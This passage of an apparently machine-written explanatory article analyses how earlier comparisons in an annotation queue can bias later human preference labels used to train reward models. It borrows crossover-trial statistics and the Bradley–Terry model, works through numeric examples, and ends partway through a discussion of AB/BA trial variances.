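# Designing annotation queues to estimate and cancel sequence effects in human feedback

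## How preference labels are collected and how order can enter them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of the models' responses. It usually has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a model on good answers written by people. They then ask annotators to compare pairs of responses, and use the choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores any response. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, justify the second stage on the grounds that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

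An annotator makes these comparisons one after another, and earlier ones may affect later ones. Someone who has just read two very bad answers may judge the next pair more leniently or more strictly, or may simply be tired. Standard reward model training ignores this. Medical researchers have to account for a similar problem in crossover trials, where each patient receives several treatments in turn and an earlier drug may still be acting during a later treatment. How much their designs and analyses can help here depends on what a preference label is and how an earlier comparison could affect it.

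### From prompt to stored label

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a protocol for judging long research reports written by AI systems. The annotator sees the query at the top of the page and two reports side by side, labeled "Report 1" and "Report 2". Software hides which model wrote each report and assigns the labels at random. The annotator notes what the query asks for and reads both reports in full before comparing how well they answer the query and how useful, complete and coherent they are. The annotator must then choose one report, with no option for a tie, and write a short reason. Annotators are expected to spend ten to fifteen minutes on each pair, and judgments made in under three minutes are flagged. At least three annotators judge every pair, and the majority choice becomes the label.

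Many labeling tasks require less work than this. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), participants received three dollars for completing a tutorial and comparing ten pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators could also rate how strong their preference was on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle.

Preference datasets usually record little about how the labels were collected. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents a preference dataset as a list of triples, each containing a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public dataset, the prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response is just "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred the other, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check the latest sources. The triple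 doesn't record which side of the screen the preferred response appeared on or what the annotator had read a minute earlier. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, the datasets open to outside analysts often include timestamps and sometimes annotator identities, but usually lack the content an annotator saw before, the time on task and the breaks. Outside analysts may therefore be unable to reconstruct the order in which annotators saw items.

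### From labels to scores: the Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo first published it in 1928, for chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount. Each response has a score r, and the chance that an annotator prefers response A to response B depends on the difference between the scores:

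$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The log-odds of choosing A over B (the logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing) equal A's score minus B's score.

Suppose A has a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and the formula gives A a 69% chance of winning. Training works in the other direction, fitting the scores to the recorded choices. If 69 of 100 annotators choose A, the log-odds are ln(69/31), or about 0.8, and the reward model fits best when its two scores differ by that amount. With a single label, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the recorded choice. The loss is 0.37 if the annotator chose A and 1.17 if the annotator chose B, so a surprising label changes the scores more than an expected one.

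Liu and colleagues note that pairwise data can identify only differences in reward, and that adding the same amount to every score leaves the fit unchanged. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4, for example, predict the same choices as any other two scores with the same difference. This determines which sequence effects matter.

The model also assumes that each choice is independent of the others once the scores are given. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, doubted this for British examiners who compared pairs of exam scripts, because examiners probably remember scripts they have already seen. In preference labeling, independence also fails if reading one pair changes how the annotator reads the next, even when no response is repeated.

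### The queue as a crossover trial

An annotation queue is the ordered list of comparisons that one annotator works through, and each position in it is a slot. A sequence effect is any influence of the queue's order on the labels. The two main kinds, period effects and carryover, have counterparts in medicine, and *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* (McKenzie, Taljaard and colleagues, 2025) defines them for trials. A period effect is a systematic difference between periods that the treatments did not cause, such as a seasonal trend or the participants' growing practice. Carryover occurs when the effect of a treatment persists into a later period.

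A period effect is a change in judgments that depends on when in the queue the annotator makes a comparison, regardless of what came before it. Carryover is the influence of an earlier comparison, or of the label the annotator gave it, on a later one. First-order carryover comes from the comparison immediately before. A side effect here is a tendency to choose the response on one side, or the one shown first, regardless of its content. Drift is a slow change in an annotator's standard that no particular earlier comparison caused. It resembles a period effect, but in the usual trial model a period effect is the same for everyone in that period, whereas two annotators can drift in opposite directions.

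The simplest crossover trial has two treatments and two orders. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* describes it: chance assigns each participant to treatment A and then B, or to B and then A, and each participant serves as their own control. Koner (2024), in *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials*, gives the traditional model, in which a measurement is a sum:

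$$\text{response} = \text{mean} + \text{period} + \text{treatment} + \text{carryover} + \text{subject} + \text{error}$$

The carryover term is the effect of the previous period's treatment, so it is zero in the first period. In labeling, the annotator is the subject, the slot is the period, and the comparison is the treatment. The measured outcome is the annotator's choice, and the treatment effect is the score difference between the two responses being compared, which is the quantity needed for the reward model.

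In a blood-pressure trial, the subject term accounts for some people having higher blood pressure than others, but a choice between two responses has no such level. The comparisons in slot 50 all share only the screen layout, so a term that shifts every choice in that slot the same way can only shift them toward the left or the right. A plain additive period effect in a queue is therefore a change in left-right bias, and the subject term is an annotator's personal lean to the left or right. Other changes over time, such as growing impatience with long answers, affect different pairs differently, and trial statisticians would call them interactions between treatment and period.

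Labeling queues also differ from crossover trials in the number of treatments. An ordinary crossover trial can use annotators as subjects. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) had 51 people complete one session with AI help and one without, in random order and 28 days apart, and found no detectable carryover. That study had two treatments, but a labeling project may have 10,000 comparisons, each with its own possible carryover, which makes almost 100 million ordered pairs of neighbors. Fifty annotators who label 200 comparisons each would produce fewer than 10,000 of those pairs. The project therefore can't estimate how one particular comparison affects another. At best, it can estimate the effect of a class of comparisons, such as those in which both responses refused the request.

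Each comparison also often gets only one label, which is weak evidence. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs again after three days, they preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. Order may cause some of that inconsistency, but much of it probably has other causes. Because the outcome is binary, a single choice is not enough to detect that its probability had moved from 69% to 77%. The problem is more a lack of information than a lack of methods, since Koner also reviews logistic models for crossover trials with yes-or-no outcomes. These models put the effects on the log-odds scale, which the Bradley–Terry model already uses.

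A medical trial and a labeling project have different purposes. The trial estimates how much better patients do on A than on B, on average. If carryover raises some measurements and lowers others by the same amount, that average may still be right. A labeling project needs accurate information about each item, and each label becomes a training example, so an error in the label for comparison 812 remains even if the label for comparison 813 has an opposite error.

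Labeling also has no natural washout, the pause that trials use to let a drug leave the body. Koner points out that such a pause removes only biological carryover. If the first treatment changed how a patient behaves, for example how faithfully they take their pills, waiting does not undo it. *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (2023) discusses an HIV prevention trial that had no passive washout because withholding protection from people at risk would have been unethical. Carryover in labeling is closer to the behavioral kind, because a memory, an expectation or a habit passes from one comparison to the next, and a break may or may not clear it.

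### Four routes into a choice

How, then, could an earlier comparison change a later choice? Let each response have its ordinary score r and some feature f, such as its length. Suppose that what came before makes every response look better by an amount m, and adds an amount d to the weight that the annotator gives the feature. The annotator then perceives each response as worth r + m + d·f. Suppose also that the annotator leans toward the left side by an amount b, and that a number a measures how strongly perceived differences govern the choice. For a left response L and a right response R, the log-odds of choosing the left one are

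$$a\,[(r_L + m + d f_L) - (r_R + m + d f_R)] + b \;=\; a\,[(r_L - r_R) + d\,(f_L - f_R)] + b$$

If nothing carries over, m, d and b are zero, a is 1, and the expression reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. The common shift m drops out of the right-hand side, leaving a, b and d.

A shift in the rater's general standard does not affect a comparison if it moves both responses equally. In the earlier example, A and B have scores of 1.2 and 0.4. If the previous pair was so bad that both now look better by 0.5, their perceived values are 1.7 and 0.9. The difference is still 0.8, and A still wins 69% of the time. Bramley gives the same algebra, which goes back to David Andrich in 1978, for examiners who differ in severity. A severe examiner places both scripts lower, and the severity cancels when one value is subtracted from the other. Andrich argued that the pairing itself removes severity, before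 any statistical model is applied. The argument does not require severity to be a fixed trait, so it applies equally to a mood that lasts for one slot.

When annotators judge items one at a time, a change in their threshold can change the labels. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, one annotator labeled 5.6% of the 2026 items "annoying" in a first batch and 10.0% in a second, labeled on a different day. Asking which of two passages was more annoying would have given some protection against such a change, because a lower threshold for annoyance would have affected both passages.

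The shift cancels only if it is equal for both responses and the annotator chooses by the difference between their scores. If the relief after a bad pair adds 0.5 to the response read first but has faded to 0.2 by the second, the difference grows from 0.8 to 1.1, and A, read first, wins 75% of the time. Hamilton and colleagues describe a derivation of the Bradley–Terry model from test-taking that shows how a shift in the annotator's standard can add noise when the second condition fails. If the annotator judges each response against a bar and exactly one clears it, the chance that it is A is 69%, however high the bar is. But exactly one response clears the bar in 45% of cases when the bar is at 0 on the score scale, and in only 19% when it is at 3. If the annotator tosses a coin in the remaining cases, A's overall chance falls from 58% to 54% as the bar rises.

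**A shift toward one side.** After choosing the right-hand response several times in a row, an annotator may feel that a left-hand choice is due. Suppose this lean toward the left, b, is 0.4, and the log-odds of choosing A would be 0.8 without it. With A on the left, the log-odds rise to 1.2 and the annotator chooses A 77% of the time. With A on the right, they fall to 0.4 and the annotator chooses A 60% of the time. The lean doesn't cancel within a comparison because it favors only the response on the left.

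A constant lean toward one position is the equivalent of home advantage in sports statistics. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) gives the usual model, in which the log-odds of a home win are the difference in merit plus a fixed amount. In 1977, Davidson and Beaver proposed a similar adjustment for presentation order, a factor that multiplies the strength of the item that comes first. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) shows that this factor becomes an added term on the log scale. A lean of 0.4 on that scale multiplies the odds by about 1.5. With carryover, the lean changes with the previous comparison or choice. Swapping sides at random stops the lean from systematically favoring one response, but the lean still affects each label.

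Earlier items can change how much weight an annotator gives to a feature. Suppose A has 300 words and B has 100, and the annotator has just read two padded essays, so every extra hundred words now counts for 0.3 less than usual. A's advantage shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2, and A wins only 55% of the time. Or suppose that B includes a safety warning and A does not, and that the previous prompt asked for help with something dangerous. If a warning is now worth 1.0 more than usual, the difference becomes −0.2 and A wins 45% of the time. This shift cancels only when the two responses have the same amount of the feature, and swapping their sides of the screen does not change it.

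This route is psychologically plausible. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of behavioral research to argue that people often construct a preference on the spot, from whichever considerations are salient at that moment. In the PRISM example, the preferred answer was more accurate but also longer and more cautious, and the label does not record which of these qualities influenced the choice. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose, as a hypothesis to test, that annotators under sustained distress come to favor responses that validate feelings immediately. They suggest that the distress could come from prompts in the preference task itself or from safety work that the same people did earlier, but they offer no direct evidence from preference labeling.

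A tired annotator may skim. If the attention multiplier a falls from 1 to 0.5, a 0.8-point advantage for A acts like 0.4, and A wins 60% of the time instead of 69%. For a pair 3 points apart, the better response's win rate drops from 95% to 82%. Lower attention alone moves the odds toward even but never changes which response is favored. Bramley's version of the formula contains the same multiplier, which analysts usually set to 1 because the unit of the scale is arbitrary. This is misleading only if the multiplier varies along the queue. Attention can fall gradually over a day, which is a period effect, or drop after one exhausting pair, which is carryover. To limit fatigue, the research-report protocol caps work at 30 pairs a day and four hours without a break, but at ten to fifteen minutes a pair, the daily cap still allows five hours or more of reading.

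A lean also has more effect when attention is low. When attention a is 0.5 and the lean is 0.4 to the left, A wins 69% of the time on the left and 50% on the right. An attentive, unbiased annotator would also choose A 69% of the time, so an analyst who looked only at labels with A on the left could not tell the two annotators apart by that share. This is one reason to store the side of the screen along with the choice.

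## Evidence that earlier items change later judgments

Most measurements of sequence effects come from tasks in which people judge one item at a time, such as rating a translation or deciding whether a tweet is hateful. An effect that is large in ratings may be small or absent in comparisons, because a shift in the annotator's overall standard applies to both items and mostly cancels. How far the evidence applies to preference labels depends on what causes the effect, and several causes could often explain the same pattern of labels.

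### Dependence on the previous label

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for carryover in existing datasets labeled by crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. They used a lagged regression, which predicts each label from the one before it:

$$Y_{i,t} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{i,t-1} + \beta_2 G_t + \eta$$

Here Y is worker i's label for the item in position t, G is an expert's label for the same item, and η is random error. If workers respond only to the item in front of them, β₁ is zero. A positive β₁ means labels tend to repeat, and a negative one means they tend to alternate. For binary labels, the researchers used the logistic version, in which β₁ is a change in log-odds.

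Two of the tasks had binary labels. In textual entailment, workers judged whether one sentence followed from another. In event ordering, they indicated which of two described events happened first. Ten workers labeled each batch, which held 20 entailment items or 10 event pairs. The regression also included the share of "true" labels that each worker gave to other items, because a worker who labels nearly everything "true" will repeat labels even if earlier items have no effect on later judgments.

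Workers tended to switch labels from one item to the next in both tasks. Among workers who matched the experts at least 60% of the time, β₁ was −0.169 for entailment and −0.567 for event ordering. The event-ordering effect is large, since a worker who is equally likely to give either answer after one label would repeat the other label only 36% of the time. When the researchers dropped only the workers who gave the same label throughout, the coefficients were −0.192 for entailment and −0.511 for event ordering.

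Mathur and colleagues write that the dependence across all workers was slightly negative in both tasks, but their table lists +0.198 for event ordering. Neither coefficient was statistically significant. A positive sign would be plausible, since workers who give every item the same label push the coefficient up.

Translation ratings showed the opposite pattern. Workers used a 100-point slider to score how well each translation preserved the meaning of a reference text, and the researchers standardized each worker's scores. β₁ was 0.030 for good workers, 0.037 for moderate ones and 0.192 for those rejected because their data failed quality checks. For good workers, β₁ fell from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item task to 0.015 in the last third, but it did not decline for rejected workers. The researchers suggest that the good workers were still settling on how to use the scale early in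 the task.

The coefficient for good workers is probably too low. This dataset had no expert scores, so the researchers used the average of at least 15 workers' scores to measure quality. These workers all saw the translations in the same order. If they all rated a translation too highly because it followed a good one, the average is also too high, and the regression attributes the excess to quality. β₁ then mainly reflects how one worker's previous score differed from the group's. If such personal differences made up half the variation in scores, an estimate of 0.030 would correspond to a true carryover of about 0.06.

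In a second analysis, without this control, Mathur and colleagues compared translations that followed a high-scoring item with those that followed a low-scoring one. The gap was 0.18 standard deviations with one worker's score per translation and still 0.12 with 15 workers' scores averaged, because averaging removes only the errors that workers do not share. The means of the high and low thirds of a normal distribution are about 2.2 standard deviations apart, so a carryover of 0.030 would produce a gap of only about 0.07, and a carryover of 0.06 would produce a gap of about 0.13. Chance may also have contributed, since the dataset had only 12 fixed orders. If better translations happened to follow good ones, averaging over workers would preserve that difference too.

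In a third kind of task, workers rated news headlines for six emotions and for how positive they were. No single emotion showed significant dependence. The dataset was small, and the six other ratings between successive ratings of the same emotion may have weakened the effect. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving every worker a different random order, so that carryover becomes independent noise and averages out across workers, though individual labels still contain the error from carryover.

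Professionals also tend to alternate their decisions. In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) studied three groups who decide one case after another. The first were US asylum judges, who take cases in order of arrival. Across 150,357 decisions, judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case. The effect was 3.3 points among judges without extreme grant rates when the two cases fell on the same day and the applicants had either both applied on their own initiative or both applied after being apprehended.

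The second group was loan officers in India, who reviewed six old loan files per session in an experiment. When their pay did not reward accuracy, officers were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a loan if they had approved the previous one. Among officers who approved between 30% and 70% of loans in other sessions, the drop was 23 points. Paying for accuracy reduced it to about 5 points.

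About 85% of the sessions in this experiment contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so after a good loan the next one really was more likely to be bad. An officer who noticed this would have had reason to alternate. Chen and colleagues doubt that any officer noticed, because the officers believed the files came at random from a large pool and alternated less when they were paid more for accuracy. The result also held when the researchers controlled for whether the current loan was good. Still, a labeling project that balances item types within short blocks would give annotators the same reason to alternate.

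The third group was baseball umpires, who call a pitch a strike or a ball depending on where it crosses the plate. Cameras recorded the location of about 1.5 million called pitches. For pitches at the same location, umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike if their last call had been a strike. They were 2.1 percentage points less likely to call a strike after two strike calls in a row, with no swing in between, than after two ball calls.

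### Assimilation, contrast and the gambler's fallacy

In assimilation, a judgment moves toward the previous item or its score, perhaps because the annotator starts from the last score and adjusts too little. In a contrast effect, the judgment moves away from the previous item, so an average translation looks poor after an excellent one. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a random sequence should even itself out quickly, so a denial seems due after two grants. Assimilation makes labels repeat, while contrast effects and the gambler's fallacy both make them alternate.

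Chen and colleagues distinguish the last two by timing. Someone with the gambler's fallacy expects a weaker case before seeing it, whereas contrast requires seeing both cases. Contrast would therefore make the next decision depend on how strong the previous case was, while the fallacy would make it depend only on how the person decided that case. For judges and loan officers, measures of the previous case's quality did not help predict the next decision once the analysis included the previous decision. This favors the gambler's fallacy, but the quality measures were imperfect, and Chen and colleagues say they cannot rule out contrast.

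The order of recent decisions largely rules out a private quota as the explanation. A judge trying to limit the number of grants would respond to how many recent cases ended in a grant, not to which came last. But judges were 3.7 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after a denial followed by a grant than after two denials, while a grant followed by a denial made no significant difference relative to two denials.

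When people report what they like, assimilation seems to be more common. In *Sequential effects in preference decision*, Chang, Kim and Cho (2017) tested this with a crossover design in which each participant rated the same neutral photograph twice, once after a photograph that other people had liked and once after one they had disliked. The 16 participants rated the neutral photographs 0.14 standard deviations higher after the liked ones. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations when 16 other participants rated faces.

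To test whether people were simply pressing the same key again, Chang and colleagues ran another experiment in which 24 participants watched the first photograph for a red dot and did not rate it. They still rated the neutral photograph 0.15 standard deviations higher after a liked one, although the result was only just significant (p = 0.048). The effect was small when the task was a yes-or-no judgment, with people responding "prefer" 51% of the time after liked photographs and 49% after disliked ones.

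Earlier items may change later judgments only when the items are similar. In *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023) had people rate 75 images three times, once in a new order. The previous image had no detectable influence on ratings of varied photographs of animals, objects, people and scenes. For photographs of sunsets, each extra point on the previous rating raised the next one by 0.12 points. The increase was 0.18 for photographs of one model in one outfit and 0.22 for ellipses rated for how squashed they looked.

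The more similar images also produced contrast. Ratings moved toward the previous score but away from the score the participant had given the previous image in the first round. For ellipses, the coefficients were +0.22 and −0.09, respectively. A single lagged coefficient like the one Mathur and colleagues estimated combines such opposing effects, so it can be near zero even when both are present.

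Sequence effects also seem to be stronger between similar items. In the asylum data, alternation was about three times as strong when two consecutive applicants had the same nationality. A queue that moves from tax advice to poetry may therefore produce less carryover than one containing 40 versions of the same request.

Earlier items can also change what people notice. In *How One Microtask Affects Another* (2016), Newell and Ruths asked crowd workers to describe ten images in their own words. In one experiment, the first five images showed food for one group and other objects for another. Both groups then described the same five images, which contained food and objects. The researchers trained a classifier to guess a worker's group from the descriptions of those shared images. Accuracy of 75% would mean the groups' descriptions differ by at least 50% in total variation distance, which is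 0% when two distributions are identical and 100% when they don't overlap. Across the experiments, earlier images shifted later descriptions by 30% to 50% on this measure, at least as much as telling workers what the research was about.

*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) reports a similar experience from one annotator. After several subjective texts in a row, the annotator felt they might have started looking for signs of objectivity and so rated the next texts as more objective than they otherwise would have. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that contrast can change how much weight annotators give a feature as well as their overall standard.

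### Fatigue, learning and change along the queue

Other studies looked for period effects. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, studied 44,550 annotations of 3,000 tweets. Each of 908 annotators received one batch of 50 tweets to mark as hate speech, offensive language or neither. Between the first and last tweet in a batch, the share marked as hate speech fell by about 2.8 percentage points and the share marked as offensive by about 4.5.

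The published slopes are −0.00057 and −0.00090 per position, with standard errors of 0.00015 and 0.00016. Those standard errors match what one would get by treating every label as independent. About 30% of labels were hate speech, and positions from 1 to 50 have a variance of 208, so the usual formula gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{44{,}550 \times 208}} \approx 0.00015$$

But the labels were not independent. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that all of the roughly 15 annotators for each batch saw its tweets in the same random order. Each position therefore held only 60 different tweets. If chance placed slightly more offensive tweets near the start, the labels would slope downward even if order had no effect on the annotators.

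Clustering the labels by tweet accounts for this. When all labels for a tweet share one position, the standard error grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where m is the number of labels per tweet, here 14.85 on average, and ρ is the correlation between two annotators' labels for the same tweet. Beck and colleagues do not report ρ, so the table shows several assumed values. For hate speech, a correlation of 0.3 would mean that two annotators agree about 71% of the time, compared with 58% by chance.

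| Assumed correlation | Hate speech: standard error | Slope as a multiple of it | Offensive language: standard error | Slope as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as published) | 0.00015 | 3.8 | 0.00016 | 5.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.00023 | 2.5 | 0.00025 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.00034 | 1.7 | 0.00036 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.00042 | 1.3 | 0.00045 | 2.0 |

A slope needs to be about twice its standard error to be significant at the usual 5% level. The hate speech slope falls below that threshold once the correlation exceeds about 0.2, while the offensive language slope stays significant up to a correlation of about 0.5. The evidence for a decline is therefore reasonable for offensive language and weak for hate speech. The researchers also found no upward slope in any of the five versions of the labeling screen, but all five used the same tweet orders, so any chance pattern in those orders would have affected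 every version.

If the decline is real, its cause is uncertain. Beck and colleagues suggest fatigue or boredom, but if annotators were clicking at random, the hate speech share would rise from 30% toward 50%. A decline in both labels fits better with annotators becoming harder to offend, or with tired annotators choosing "no" by default.

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that annotators were labeling automatically. Three students labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. The mean length of runs, or unbroken sequences of the same label, rose from 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, with a clear trend for two of the three annotators. Chance-corrected agreement between annotators fell from 0.92 to 0.60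 over the project.

Longer runs could reflect a change in the mix of labels rather than less thought. In the final dataset, about 15% of tweets were positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. Independent labels in those proportions would have a mean run length of about 1.6, which is between the early and late figures. If the mix changed to 15% positive, 30% negative and 55% neutral, the mean would rise to 1.7 even if consecutive labels were still independent. To show that annotators were on autopilot, the researchers would need to compare the runs with those expected by chance from each annotator's label mix in each batch.

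Accuracy can also change differently from one annotator to another. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows annotators as they sort images into ten categories. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse. Another improved at first, stayed near perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. The researchers chose these annotators because their accuracy changed clearly, so the examples don't show how common such changes are.

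An analyst who sees only the overall trend may mistake a change between days for fatigue. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, one annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose between two batches but was flat within each. The other annotator's rate was flat after the first fifth of the queue. The study also used hidden repeats, which are items that an annotator sees again later without notice. The two annotators gave the same label again in 61 and 67 of 80 cases, and the labels that changed showed no clear shift in either direction.

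### Which effects should reach comparisons

No published study appears to have measured carryover between consecutive comparisons of AI responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet tested their hypothesis about distressed annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in two preference datasets was systematic and directional, but they did not test whether order caused it. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) reports an experiment in which people judged pairs of responses in both orders, which measures the effect of a response's position within its pair, not the influence of an earlier pair.

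The closest studies examined how response times changed along the queue, rather than whether earlier items changed later choices. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators each compared 60 pairs of short stories, taking a median of 5.2 minutes per pair. The researchers checked each annotator's pace for fatigue and report that the fastest annotator kept a steady pace, with no sign of rushing. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), people chose between posts in 15 content moderation dilemmas. Their average time fell from 31.7 seconds on the first pair to 13.2 on the last. The researchers attribute this to learning, but response times alone can't rule out skimming.

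*Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022) tested whether the order in which students first saw projects affected their later choices between them. When students compared pairs of projects they had given the same grade, there was no significant difference in how often the earlier or later project won (p = 0.39). However, one comparison could still affect the next without favoring early or late projects overall.

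With so little direct evidence, the best guide is the kind of shift each study found. Changes in a general standard should mostly disappear when annotators compare two responses. Such changes include much of the carryover in translation ratings, the higher ratings after liked photographs, and any change in how easily annotators take offense. The early carryover in translation ratings may be especially irrelevant, since annotators comparing two responses have no 100-point scale to get used to. *Analysis of Pleasantness Evoked by Various Airborne Ultrasound Tactile Stimuli* (2023) makes a similar argument for comparing sensations on the skin, because participants can concentrate on the two stimuli. This argument is plausible for changes in a general standard, but not for every sequence effect.

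Alternation is more likely to persist in comparisons, because it becomes a lean toward one side. The event-ordering task is the closest existing evidence, because workers chose between two items on every screen. A coefficient of −0.567 amounts to a lean of about 0.28 toward the side not chosen last time. In preference labeling, a response that should win 69% of the time would then win 75% of the time if the labeler had just chosen the other side, and 63% if the labeler had just chosen the same side.

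That estimate is probably too high for careful preference labeling. Loan officers alternated less when their pay depended more on accuracy and when they spent longer on the current file, and judges alternated about half as much when consecutive cases fell on different days. An annotator who spends ten minutes reading two reports has more evidence than a worker sorting short sentences, and more time to forget the last choice. Quick comparisons of short answers are closer to the tasks in which researchers found alternation.

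Sequence effects should alter close comparisons the most. Among umpires, the effect was 10 to 15 times as large for pitches near the edge of the strike zone as for obvious ones. A constant shift in log-odds could produce such a difference even if umpires relied no more on the previous call when the pitch was hard to judge. They were right on about 60% of the ambiguous pitches and 99% of the obvious ones, and a small shift in log-odds moves a 60% probability about 24 times as far as a 99% one. Similarly, a constant bias would rarely change the choice between a good response and a terrible one, but it could often decide between two that are nearly equal. Labels for close pairs already tend to be unreliable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on "much better" judgments because annotators repeated their slight preferences too inconsistently.

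Fatigue should also affect comparisons, but differently. A tired annotator who would answer "no" to a question about one tweet has no equivalent answer when choosing between two responses. The annotator may choose at random, keep clicking the same side or use a tie option if available. The declines that Beck and colleagues measured are therefore weak evidence about the size or direction of the effect on preferences.

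Shifts in attention to particular features may matter most, because comparing two responses does not usually cancel them. The image descriptions show that five earlier items can change what people notice, and the Estonian annotator's account suggests that the same can happen when people judge texts. An annotator who has just read several answers with invented facts may check the next pair for errors and pay less attention to its tone. No one has measured how often this happens with AI responses or how long it lasts.

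## What a two-period crossover trial can and cannot separate

There are no published measurements of carryover between preference comparisons, so a labeling team that worries about it has to look for it in its own data. The AB/BA trial is the simplest design in which treatment, period and carryover can all affect the results. Statisticians have argued since the 1960s about how to separate these effects, and one method that textbooks long recommended made the problem worse.

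### Four averages

In an AB/BA trial, one group takes A first and the other takes B first, so the results come down to four averages, one for each group in each period. In the notation that Koner uses, μ is the overall mean, π the effect of a period, τ the effect of the current treatment and λ the carryover from the previous one:

$$\begin{array}{lll} & \text{Period 1} & \text{Period 2} \\ \text{Group AB} & \mu+\pi_1+\tau_A & \mu+\pi_2+\tau_B+\lambda_A \\ \text{Group BA} & \mu+\pi_1+\tau_B & \mu+\pi_2+\tau_A+\lambda_B \end{array}$$

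The trial's purpose is to estimate the treatment difference, τ = τ(A) − τ(B). Subtracting each patient's second result from the first removes everything that is constant about the patient. The average differences in the two groups are then

$$D_{AB} = (\pi_1-\pi_2)+\tau-\lambda_A, \qquad D_{BA} = (\pi_1-\pi_2)-\tau-\lambda_B$$

The period effect is the same in both, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other. Halving the result gives the within-subject estimate:

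$$\tfrac{1}{2}(D_{AB}-D_{BA}) = \tau-\tfrac{1}{2}(\lambda_A-\lambda_B)$$

The estimate is therefore off by half the difference between the two carryovers. Equal carryover does not bias the estimate, because it changes everyone's second result by the same amount, just as a period effect does. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that carryover can vary from person to person without biasing the estimate, as long as its average is the same in both groups.

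Suppose a trial compares two painkillers, A and B, and scores relief from 0 to 100. Without carryover, patients on B would score 50 in period 1 and 52 in period 2, and A would add 6 points in either period. Suppose also that A's effect carries over, adding 4 points to the next period's score, while B's does not. The group that takes A first averages 56 in both periods, because the carryover raises its second score from 52. The group that takes B first averages 50 and then 58. A appears to add 0 points in the first group and 8 in the second, so the average of the two gives an estimate of 4 instead of 6. If B also carried over 4 points, the second group's period 2 average would be 62, the apparent effects would be 0 and 12, and the estimate would be correct.

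Carryover hides part of A's advantage in this example, but carryover in the opposite direction can exaggerate a difference. *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* shows that this second kind produces too many false positives, while carryover like the painkiller's only makes a real effect harder to detect.

### Three explanations for the same results

A researcher who sees the averages 56, 56, 50 and 58 doesn't know that A had a lingering effect. At least three accounts fit them perfectly:

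| Explanation | Advantage of A over B | Change on B from period 1 to period 2 | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal carryover | 6 | +2 | A leaves 4 points behind |
| Different groups | 4 | +4 | AB patients score 2 points higher in both periods |
| Treatment-by-period interaction | 6 in period 1, 2 in period 2 | +6 | Nothing |

The within-subject estimate of 4 is wrong if the explanation is carryover, right if the groups differ, and the correct average of the two periods if the treatment effect changed. These effects are aliased, meaning the design cannot tell them apart because they change the data in the same way. Koner explains that four averages allow three comparisons, and treatment and period use up two of them, which leaves one for everything else. *Crossover trials, degrees of freedom, the carryover problem and its dual* (Senn and Hildebrand, 1991) describes carryover as just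 one form of treatment-by-period interaction.

With random assignment, the group difference shrinks toward zero as the trial grows. Random assignment does not remove the interaction, so even a very large AB/BA trial could not show whether A's effect had lingered or had weakened over time.

In a trial of ordinary size, chance differences between groups are a serious problem too. The usual test for carryover adds up each patient's two results and compares the groups' average totals. Both totals contain both treatments and both periods, so in theory they differ only by λ, the difference between the carryovers. In the example, the totals are 112 and 108, which gives the correct λ of 4. But adding a patient's results keeps the stable differences between people that subtracting them removed. With n patients per group, a variance of σ² within patients and σₛ² between them, Koner gives these variances:

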